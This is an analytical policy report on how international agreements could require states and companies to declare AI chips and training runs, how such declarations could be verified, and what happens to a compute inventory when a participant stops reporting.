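No international regime requires anyone to declare AI chips, data centres or training runs. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Either government can use such a channel to warn or question the other, but neither receives a list of the other's hardware. The White House accord with six American companies that same month is voluntary.

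The binding duties are in national or regional law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission is therefore told about large models but does not get an inventory of chips. China requires providers of public generative AI services to register with its internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion, regardless of how much computing power is involved.

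The United States briefly planned something closer to an inventory. An executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, along with the location and capacity of any computing cluster equal to roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Export law still imposes a narrower duty. Data centres abroad can apply to become "validated end users", which lets them receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that in return they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. This duty binds only operators that chose to apply, and the general record-keeping rules for exports do not require inventory logs.

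### Declaring chips

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a short treaty text, is the simplest proposal for an international declaration. States would ban AI systems above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, regulate those above 10<sup>21</sup>, and report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to the relevant international authorities. The text does not define a large concentration, set a deadline or specify how often states must report. One state could list every site with at least 100 chips and another only sites with at least 100,000, and both could claim to have complied. The treaty leaves the creation of an inspectorate and the rules for outside investigators to later negotiation.

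In a 2023 study of nuclear verification, Baker set out a fuller list of declarations. States would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also declare the machines that make such chips. Chips suitable for data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker presents this scheme to show that nuclear methods could be adapted to chips, and does not recommend it as policy.

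The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains 15 draft articles with a commentary on each. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it day to day.

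Under this draft, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, in one place or networked together, would have to be in a declared facility. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals would be affected. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off good chips as scrap.

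The figure of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s run at half their peak speed in a fast, low-precision number format. The group would then perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second, reaching 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in about two years. An undeclared group at the limit could therefore do small runs, but a prohibited run would take impractically long.

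That reasoning holds for one group, but fifty such groups could together reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two weeks if their owner could coordinate them without much loss of speed. The draft forbids networking small groups for this purpose and restricts research on distributed training, but the register would not show the groups. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume as a precaution that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one. On that assumption, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

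Small clusters are also much harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. Their limit is 16, and at that size outsiders would depend on the state's own police, sales records and honesty.

Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues both set a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but they count operations differently. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas Scher and colleagues count either 16-bit equivalents or the total in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. AI chips work much faster on shorter numbers, so a declared total means little until the parties agree on how to count.

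### Krawec's hardware inventory report

Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. One equivalent, the Hardware Inventory Report, corresponds to a nuclear plant's physical inventory listing. In it, a developer or data centre operator would list its AI chips and the ordinary processors, circuit boards, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems around them. The report would go privately to a central authority, as nuclear declarations do, because companies would be more willing to file it if competitors could not read it.

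Declaring cooling and networking equipment as well as chips helps inspectors check the chip count, because the equipment should match the number of chips. An operator that declared 5,000 chips and enough cooling for 20,000 would need to explain the excess cooling. Chips are more like sealed nuclear fuel assemblies, which inspectors can simply count, than like uranium powder.

Krawec gave the itemised inventory a low feasibility rating because no central body could demand it. A voluntary scheme, in which developers publish summaries of their compute use or announce outside audits, got a medium rating. Developers already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, but each company decides what to include. A public database of news, patents, company announcements and shipping records got a high rating because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. The options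 rated more feasible would provide weaker evidence, and the itemised inventory would be the most useful of the three for establishing how many chips a company has.

### Declaring what the chips do

A nuclear inspectorate has done most of its job once it knows where all the uranium is. A chip inventory is less informative, because the same chips can run a model for customers one week and train a prohibited one the next without moving. Several proposals would therefore have participants also declare how they use their chips.

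The MIRI draft would require a state to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP before it starts, including all the code and data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

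*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how AI chips are used. Its scheme covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Participants would declare the models, data and code involved, preferably through technology that lets a verifier test them without seeing their contents. Verifiers would have to establish that the declared work was what the participant claimed and obeyed the rules, that it accounted for all the activity of the known data centres, and that there were no hidden data centres. The last two tasks raise the problem of completeness again, first for the records of chip activity and then for the list of data centres.

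| Proposal | What participants would declare | Who declares, and to whom | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips | States, to international authorities | Left to negotiation |
| Baker | Each advanced AI chip, and the machines that make them | States, to an international organisation | Factory monitoring, sampling, searches for undeclared chips |
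| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code in large-scale computing | The party under verification, to its verifiers | Chip features, attached devices, staff and intelligence |
| Harack and colleagues | Evidence that data centres follow agreed rules | States, to one another | Verification hardware and a jointly trusted data centre |
| Krawec | All hardware in a data centre | Developers or operators, to a central authority | Comparison with open sources and inspections |
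| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | States, to the technical body | Continuous monitoring on site, challenge inspections, intelligence |

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would pass everything it received, including participants' declarations, unfiltered to the United States and China so that the two governments could check each other. Any other state that joined would therefore be giving both of them the location of its largest computing sites, much as Iran's declarations reach the United States through the IAEA's Board.

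### Checking the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure similar to nuclear safeguards. Verifiers first establish a baseline by locating the chips, either at the factory or through self-reports and inspections. They then maintain continuity of knowledge by monitoring the chips, so that they do not have to locate them again.

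Manufacturers' records give verifiers a chip total that does not come from the owner. Suppose these records show that 100,000 chips went to a country, but its register lists only 92,000. The country then has to account for the other 8,000, whether they were resold, scrapped or hidden. The IAEA similarly matches imports with exports, but the method is more promising for chips because so few firms make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

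The method is weaker where a state makes its own chips, as China increasingly does, because the factory records then come from the state being checked. Baker suggests adding instruments on the production machines, checks on raw material purchases, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves the factory. Records also become less reliable after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that sell to many small resellers worldwide. They consider it infeasible to follow the papers for every chip and propose tracing a random sample, although someone can still forge the documents.

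Verifiers can test a register by visiting a site. In Baker's version, inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the declared list, and the operator has to produce those chips. The formula for sampling uranium containers works here too. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips and has secretly sent away 1,000 of them, inspectors need to check only 23 to have a 90 per cent chance of asking for a missing one. They need to check 228 if 100 are gone, and 1,341 if only 16 are gone. Site inspections are therefore better at catching the removal of a large part of a cluster than the removal of a few chips at a time.

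Sampling from the list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Inspectors would look for those by counting the chips in the server rooms, searching rooms that supposedly have none, and comparing the building with its plans. An operator could also claim that the requested chips had just left for another site. Baker proposes requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them, so that this excuse would rarely work.

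Serial-number labels can also be put on the wrong equipment. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should confirm the identity of their hosts, check stickers for tampering and test that the machines work. They also suggest asking an owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. An owner that had sold its chips could not return them, and a laboratory examination would expose a dummy.

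Another method checks a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km round trip, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. A quick reply proves that the chip is near because the owner cannot speed it up, but a slow one may only mean that the network was busy or the owner delayed it. Replies to several servers narrow the area further.

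This depends on the reply coming from that chip. The chip signs its messages with a secret key stored inside it, and Scher and Thiergart identify protecting that key as the main security problem. Someone who extracted the key could install it in a computer near the server, and that computer would answer while the chip worked in another country. The method also reveals little about chips in shipment or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald still rate it as highly effective and not invasive, and would use it for continuous monitoring, with video or physical inspections when something looked wrong. But they count a check as useful if it makes smuggling more expensive. An arms control treaty would need a higher standard, because its verifiers would face a government with the skill and money to attack the chip itself.

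### Checking the work

To check how a participant used its chips, verifiers could draw up a balance of computing time, like the material balance at a nuclear plant. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator declares how it used them, and the verifiers confirm as much as they can, then assess whether the unexplained remainder is enough computing time to commit a violation.

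Suppose the verifiers can account for all but 300,000 of the month's chip-hours, about 4 per cent. At 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, one chip-hour supplies about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so the unexplained time could have supplied 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. This is 43 times the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, and gaps of this size would add up to enough for a prohibited run in less than three months. To rule out a single unreported run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the verifiers would have to account for 99.9 per cent of the month's chip-hours.

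Verifiers can confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Verifiers choose a stretch between two copies, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier copy, and check whether they get the later one. Repeating a few random stretches takes far less compute than repeating the whole run, but verifiers need the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and acknowledge that building one would be difficult.

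Limiting the connections between chips would require less disclosure. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and only a very slow link to the outside. Such a group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not read any code.

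Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each meant to be capable of verifying compliance by itself once fully developed:

- security features inside the chips, which would log their activity
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
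- national intelligence

The last three could start fairly soon, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The first three are likely to remain open to circumvention until engineers solve a long list of problems. Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified centre for sensitive calculations. Because one state can learn little by itself about what another's computers are calculating, the scheme relies on cooperative checks, which need the active participation of the state under examination.

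### When a party stops reporting

None of these proposals contains a detailed procedure for a party that stops reporting but stays in the agreement. Miotti's treaty would leave disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. States would report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, but a missing hardware report would not by itself count as suspected development. A state could withdraw by citing extraordinary events, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the withdrawal would take effect after six months.

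Baker's chip accounts are designed to detect secret production, diversion and tampering, and they include no step for open refusal. Baker mentions Russia's suspension of New START but sets it aside because it was not a subtle evasion of the checks. Krawec proposes an inventory report but likewise gives no rule for an operator that stops filing it. Harack and colleagues analyse types of agreement but do not draft one.

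Baker and colleagues write in a footnote that if a party refuses to cooperate, others could presume that it has broken the substantive rules, or the agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation. The second option is much easier to defend, because honest participants may also refuse, and establishing a procedural violation doesn't require inferring their motives. A participant could be penalized simply for missing the deadline to submit its register.

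The MIRI draft covers enforcement in the most detail, though no article deals specifically with suspended reporting. A state that missed its 90-day update would breach Article V. Any party could then raise a concern under Article XI, and the state would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the Executive Council could help adjudicate. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

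However, the Council takes such decisions by consensus, and the draft does not exclude a member from voting on its own case. The United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, could therefore block a finding against itself. Each could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, since Article X requires the same consensus. Enforcement would be much weaker against them than against other states, which would have to open a site within 24 hours if the Council called a challenge inspection. Inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year in each country.

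Article VII comes closest to a rule for lost access. If the technical body decides that its methods can no longer give enough assurance about how chips are being used, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved instruments must continually confirm that they stay off. This improves on nuclear safeguards by putting the burden on the owner. But if a state had just sent the inspectors home, compliance would depend on its good faith unless the chips contained a mechanism that switched them off automatically.

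Protective Actions range from cyberattacks to the seizure or bombing of AI hardware. Article XII allows them, as a last resort, where there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, prohibited activities aimed at superintelligence. The draft creates a presumption of this aim when someone develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits, but not when a report is missing, so governments would have to argue over whether a missing report was sufficient evidence. Other parties would agree in advance not to treat a measured attack as a provocation.

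States would gather their chips at declared sites and register the locations with a technical body that passes them to Washington and Beijing. The same agreement sets out when others may destroy those sites, which could give a state reason to stop reporting. Iran made the corresponding complaint about its uranium. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in consolidating chips because it makes them easier to disable. The draft also has a clause that would fit Iran's "special measures" of June 2025. In an emergency, a state could move chips for safety or security reasons and notify the technical body as soon as practicable. The body would then verify the move, but only with the state's cooperation.

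Withdrawal would be far harder than under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must help others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must send all its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to places under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would remain exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, with North Korea in mind, that such barriers are difficult to enforce. The barriers may also encourage a reluctant state to suspend cooperation instead of withdrawing. If it stayed in and stopped updating its register, it would keep its large clusters until the Council agreed on what to do, whereas announcing its departure would require it to give them up or disable them within a year.

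## What a suspension would do to a compute inventory

Inspectors had verified about 98 per cent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before they lost access to its enrichment plants. A compute reporting regime would probably start from a much weaker baseline, because nobody has a verified count of the world's AI chips and some owners got theirs illegally.

### What a first declaration would leave out

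Researchers have most closely studied the chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates the total at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with 90 per cent confidence. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

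Epoch averaged two estimates of the AI compute smuggled into China. The first started with indictments and press reports of chips allegedly diverted from legitimate supply chains, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by a plausible range of sales per dealer and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves, which gave a median of 700,000.

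The weakest input is the share of smuggling that investigators have found. Epoch's central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25 per cent, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent and says the evidence cannot settle the matter. Averaging the two estimates also narrows the final range, so the true uncertainty may be larger. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with Epoch is weak confirmation, since both studies draw on the same earlier estimate for 2024. ChinaTalk also raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single smuggling case. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade records and warned that this almost certainly understates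 the volume.

The top of Epoch's range is five and a half times the bottom. VERTIC's range for North Korea's highly enriched uranium at the end of 2023 was proportionally only a little wider, and no inspector has ever measured that uranium.

Legally sold chips are easier to trace, at least to an owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million were in a general category for China and 3.36 million belonged to "other" owners. Most of the "other" owners are probably not hiding, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists them as smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

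Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the share at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage tripled in about a year, which suggests that much of the missing hardware could be found by looking for it. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of a typical range is about twice the lower end.

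Honest mistakes in an inventory can be as large as the estimated amount of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisation found it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "other" category. The error had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, more than the median estimate for all chips smuggled to China. If inspectors found a gap that large in a national register, they would have to work out whether it came from a spreadsheet error or a secret data centre.

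A mandatory declaration would fill many of these gaps, because most owners know what they own. Smuggled chips would be harder to account for. Selling them is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch, so their owners might not fear the police there, but declaring the chips would expose the supply route and could lead to demands for their return. If a suspension came before inspectors had accounted for these chips, the last verified inventory would already have a large uncertainty.

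### Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide the verifiers' work into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for a violation, and they ask how this would affect each task.

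They consider misuse at monitored sites manageable at any size, because verifiers watch every chip there and could have the whole site switched off if in doubt. They are also fairly optimistic about new chips, since verifiers could monitor or halt the few factories that make them. Hidden chips are much harder to find at smaller sites, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks similar |
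|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably recognise sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), or 10,000 H100-equivalents. This threshold comes from one public study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it. Four sites is a small sample, and recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Epoch warns that its own search may miss sites below 100 MW, and that some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling equipment outside. Intelligence agencies, however, may do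 better than researchers who use public sources.

In this scheme, verifiers need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because every new chip after that goes straight to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not discuss a participant that stops cooperating, but one can infer from their scheme that a suspension would turn the participant's whole monitored stock into hidden capacity at once. Verifiers could no longer see what the chips were doing, have them switched off, or confirm that they were still at their registered locations. Finding hidden chips, the hardest of the verifiers' three tasks, would then have to cover all the chips that the other two had kept under control.

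Some chips would be easier to follow than others. Verifiers would still have the addresses, serial numbers and last count, and a large data centre cannot move. Analysts could keep estimating a site's power from the number and size of its cooling units. Epoch finds that such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. They can show that a site is large, but an owner could remove 20,000 of 100,000 chips without changing the estimate, because the cooling units would still be on the roof.

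Outside observers also cannot tell whether a site is serving customers or training a prohibited model, since both use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. From the day of the suspension, they would therefore no longer know how the participant was using its chips, even if they knew for years afterward where its large sites were.

### How quickly a violation could happen

The duration of a training run is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips times the useful speed of each chip. The table uses an assumed speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second for an H100, about 40 per cent of its peak.

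| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,200,000 | 35 minutes | 6 hours | 2.4 days | 24 days |

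The MIRI draft's estimate that 16 chips would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP assumes faster arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimate that two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so 10,000 H100s could train either in roughly two weeks or less.

The largest known site in September 2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, and the record has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That puts Colossus 2 at nearly 1.2 million, close to the last row of the table.

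For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a month. Monthly inspections would be barely tolerable for a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a site with 100,000 chips, although inspectors might arrive as the run was finishing. They would be useless for a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, since even 10,000 chips could complete ten prohibited runs between visits. To check at least twice in the time a violation takes, inspectors would have to visit the 10,000-chip site every day and a half. In practice, this means continuous monitoring, which a suspension would end.

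Other governments would notice the refusal immediately, but they would have little time to act. The MIRI draft gives a state five days to clarify a concern, and 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days. After finding Iran in non-compliance, the IAEA Board took nearly 15 months to report it to the Security Council. In that time, 100,000 chips could complete fifteen runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, one after another.

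These times assume that the participant has its code and data ready, that nothing goes wrong, and that all the chips can work efficiently on one run. A developer trying something new would also need to run many experiments first. The IAEA's conversion times for uranium make a similar assumption about preparation. This assumption is reasonable if the participant plans its suspension, but less reasonable if the suspension follows a sudden attack or a political crisis.

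How long a violation takes depends heavily on the limit chosen. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would prohibit training above a set level, ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips would need more than nine months to exceed the highest limit, long enough for governments to negotiate, impose sanctions or threaten stronger action. But that limit would also let everyone legally train much more capable models.

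Even if inspections fully resumed, counting the chips would not show what they had done during the suspension. Suppose inspectors return after six months and find all 10,000 declared chips in place. Those chips could have performed about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the meantime, enough for some 60 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each. Electricity bills might lower that maximum by showing that the site had been idle for part of the time.

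### How chips differ from uranium

Chips and enriched uranium can both be moved by lorry, but uranium is just as dangerous in a tunnel as in a declared store, while chips need power, cooling and fast connections to be of any use. An owner who wanted to move 100,000 chips would need another large data centre, and even companies that build the biggest ones quickly take well over a few weeks. That delay helps verifiers with large clusters, but a participant can move a small one more easily, since 100 H100s and their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre container.

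*Power and cooling* also favour the verifiers, at least above the floor of roughly 10 MW, because chips need both to run and stored uranium needs neither. This advantage is shrinking. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that leading chips do about 40 per cent more computation per watt each year. If this continued for five years, a site just below 10 MW could hold more than 50,000 H100-equivalents. Less efficient chips are easier to spot because they use more power for the same computation. The Horinger site needs about 170 MW for its computing equipment, whereas H100s with the same total speed would need about 105 MW, according to figures in Scher and Thiergart.

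Deliberate concealment would make all these signs less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence. People may be a better source than satellites for finding a well-hidden site. Baker and colleagues point out that suppliers of specialised data centre parts keep records, and that a widely scattered network would probably need many accomplices.

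*Dependence on foreign supply* is the verifiers' strongest advantage over most countries. Iran builds its own centrifuges, but very few states could replace the chips they import from TSMC's factories. If suppliers stopped deliveries when a state suspended its reports, its stock would grow slowly or not at all. China is the main exception. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies made about 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to China, though its range for the total is 1.8 to 4.8 million. Some chips would also be smuggled past an embargo. Epoch's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 40,000 a month, were smuggled in 2025 while export controls were in force.

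The largest category in ChinaTalk's estimate, about a million H100-equivalents, is chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet. If China suspended its reports, the host countries could still inspect those chips and cut off the users. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, because a state can't enrich uranium remotely in another country's plant. But the hosts' access to the chips helps only if they know who is using them, and ChinaTalk describes remote access as the most uncertain part of its estimate.

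Chips age much faster than uranium-235, which lasts for hundreds of millions of years. For leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onwards, Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A state that could not buy new chips would therefore fall behind its rivals, which makes a long suspension less attractive. But ageing does little to enforce a fixed limit on compute, because old chips can still perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations.

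*Growth* makes the verifiers' task harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a participant's stock had grown at that rate since its last report, a register one year old would cover less than two-fifths of it. Iran's uranium stock changed much less once its enrichment plants had stopped. The simple upper bound for a growing stock would become useless within a year or two if the participant could still get chips.

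*Everyday civilian use* mostly hurts the verifiers too. Few civilian activities need uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so an unexplained stock of it is alarming in itself. Companies use AI chips to rank search results, choose advertisements and rent computing power to customers, so a busy data centre arouses no suspicion. A government that shut one down to punish a suspension would also hurt many people who had nothing to do with it. Civilian use does help the verifiers in one way, because an owner who secretly switches 100,000 chips from paying customers to a prohibited run gives up a month of income from them, and the customers may notice.

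The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied. If someone diverts 25 kg of uranium-235, inspectors can remove the danger by recovering it. A model is a file that its owner can copy to other computers without changing the chip inventory, and destroying the chips that trained it does not destroy the copies. Late detection of diverted uranium is still useful, because the state has to turn the material into weapons and can make only a limited number. If a prohibited training run is detected after it has finished, detection may not prevent anything, although other governments could still try to restrict how the owner uses the model.

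### When a company stops reporting

A company that stops reporting has less power to resist than a state, as long as its own government wants the report. Police can search its buildings and courts can fine it. If the government protects the company, other countries face much the same problem as if the government itself had suspended cooperation.

In an intermediate case, a single company refuses to declare its chips while its government acts in good faith. The government can declare only the chips it knows about, so the refusal may leave a gap in the national register, and that gap could be very large. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their average share at the end of 2025 was 14 per cent each, whereas Epoch estimates from customs data that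 all of China received only about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022.

Other companies could supply some of the missing information. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so if either stopped reporting, its cloud providers could report how many chips it was renting and for how long. If a cloud provider stopped, its customers might declare their training runs. This backup does not exist where one company both owns the chips and trains the models, as Google does for much of its work. It also requires companies to share what they know about their customers. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would say.

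Sellers can also provide a check. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The comparison revealed a gap of about 50,000 processors without any declaration from Megaspeed, but not where they were. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

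## Designs meant to survive a suspension

When a participant stops reporting, others may still hold evidence about its chips or have some control over them. Suppliers have sales records, chipmakers decide who gets the next delivery, and a host country can lock a data centre on its own territory. Several proposals rely on such evidence and control. Nobody has tried them in an international AI agreement, so any judgement of them rests on how they should work and on the record of similar measures in arms control.

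### Reports from suppliers, cloud firms and buyers

A chip on its way to a data centre leaves records with several companies. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could match the export licence and invoice with the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the receiving warehouse's logs. In a compute reporting regime, chipmakers and resellers could file such records directly with the verifying body, and cloud firms could report how much computing power each customer rents. Verifiers would compare these reports with the participant's own register.

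After a suspension the register goes out of date, but foreign suppliers can keep reporting their deliveries. Suppose a participant had 100,000 verified chips when it stopped cooperating, and suppliers deliver another 12,000 over the next six months. It then has at most 112,000 chips, plus any it made at home or smuggled in. Without the suppliers' figures, observers might have to assume that its stock had grown as fast as the world's, 2.6-fold a year, which would give about 161,000 chips after six months.

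These records set an upper limit on the number of chips but do not show where they are or what they are doing. American export filings, for instance, add up shipments over time and do not record what a site holds today. Cloud firms can reveal more, because they still run the chips that a participant's companies rent abroad. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity each customer gets, and expect this to be moderately effective.

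Forgery is the main weakness of document checks. Avellar and Grunewald think these checks work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, and a government can be more sophisticated than that. Separate filings from companies in several countries would make forgery harder, since the forger would have to falsify every matching record. But this helps only while the companies are outside the participant's control. A state with its own chip industry could stop its manufacturers from filing on the day it suspended its own reports.

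### Control of new supply

The companies that file these reports could also stop selling to a participant that stops cooperating. Since so few firms make the essential parts and machines, Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt all production of new AI chips in the worst case. Cutting off one participant would be a much smaller step.

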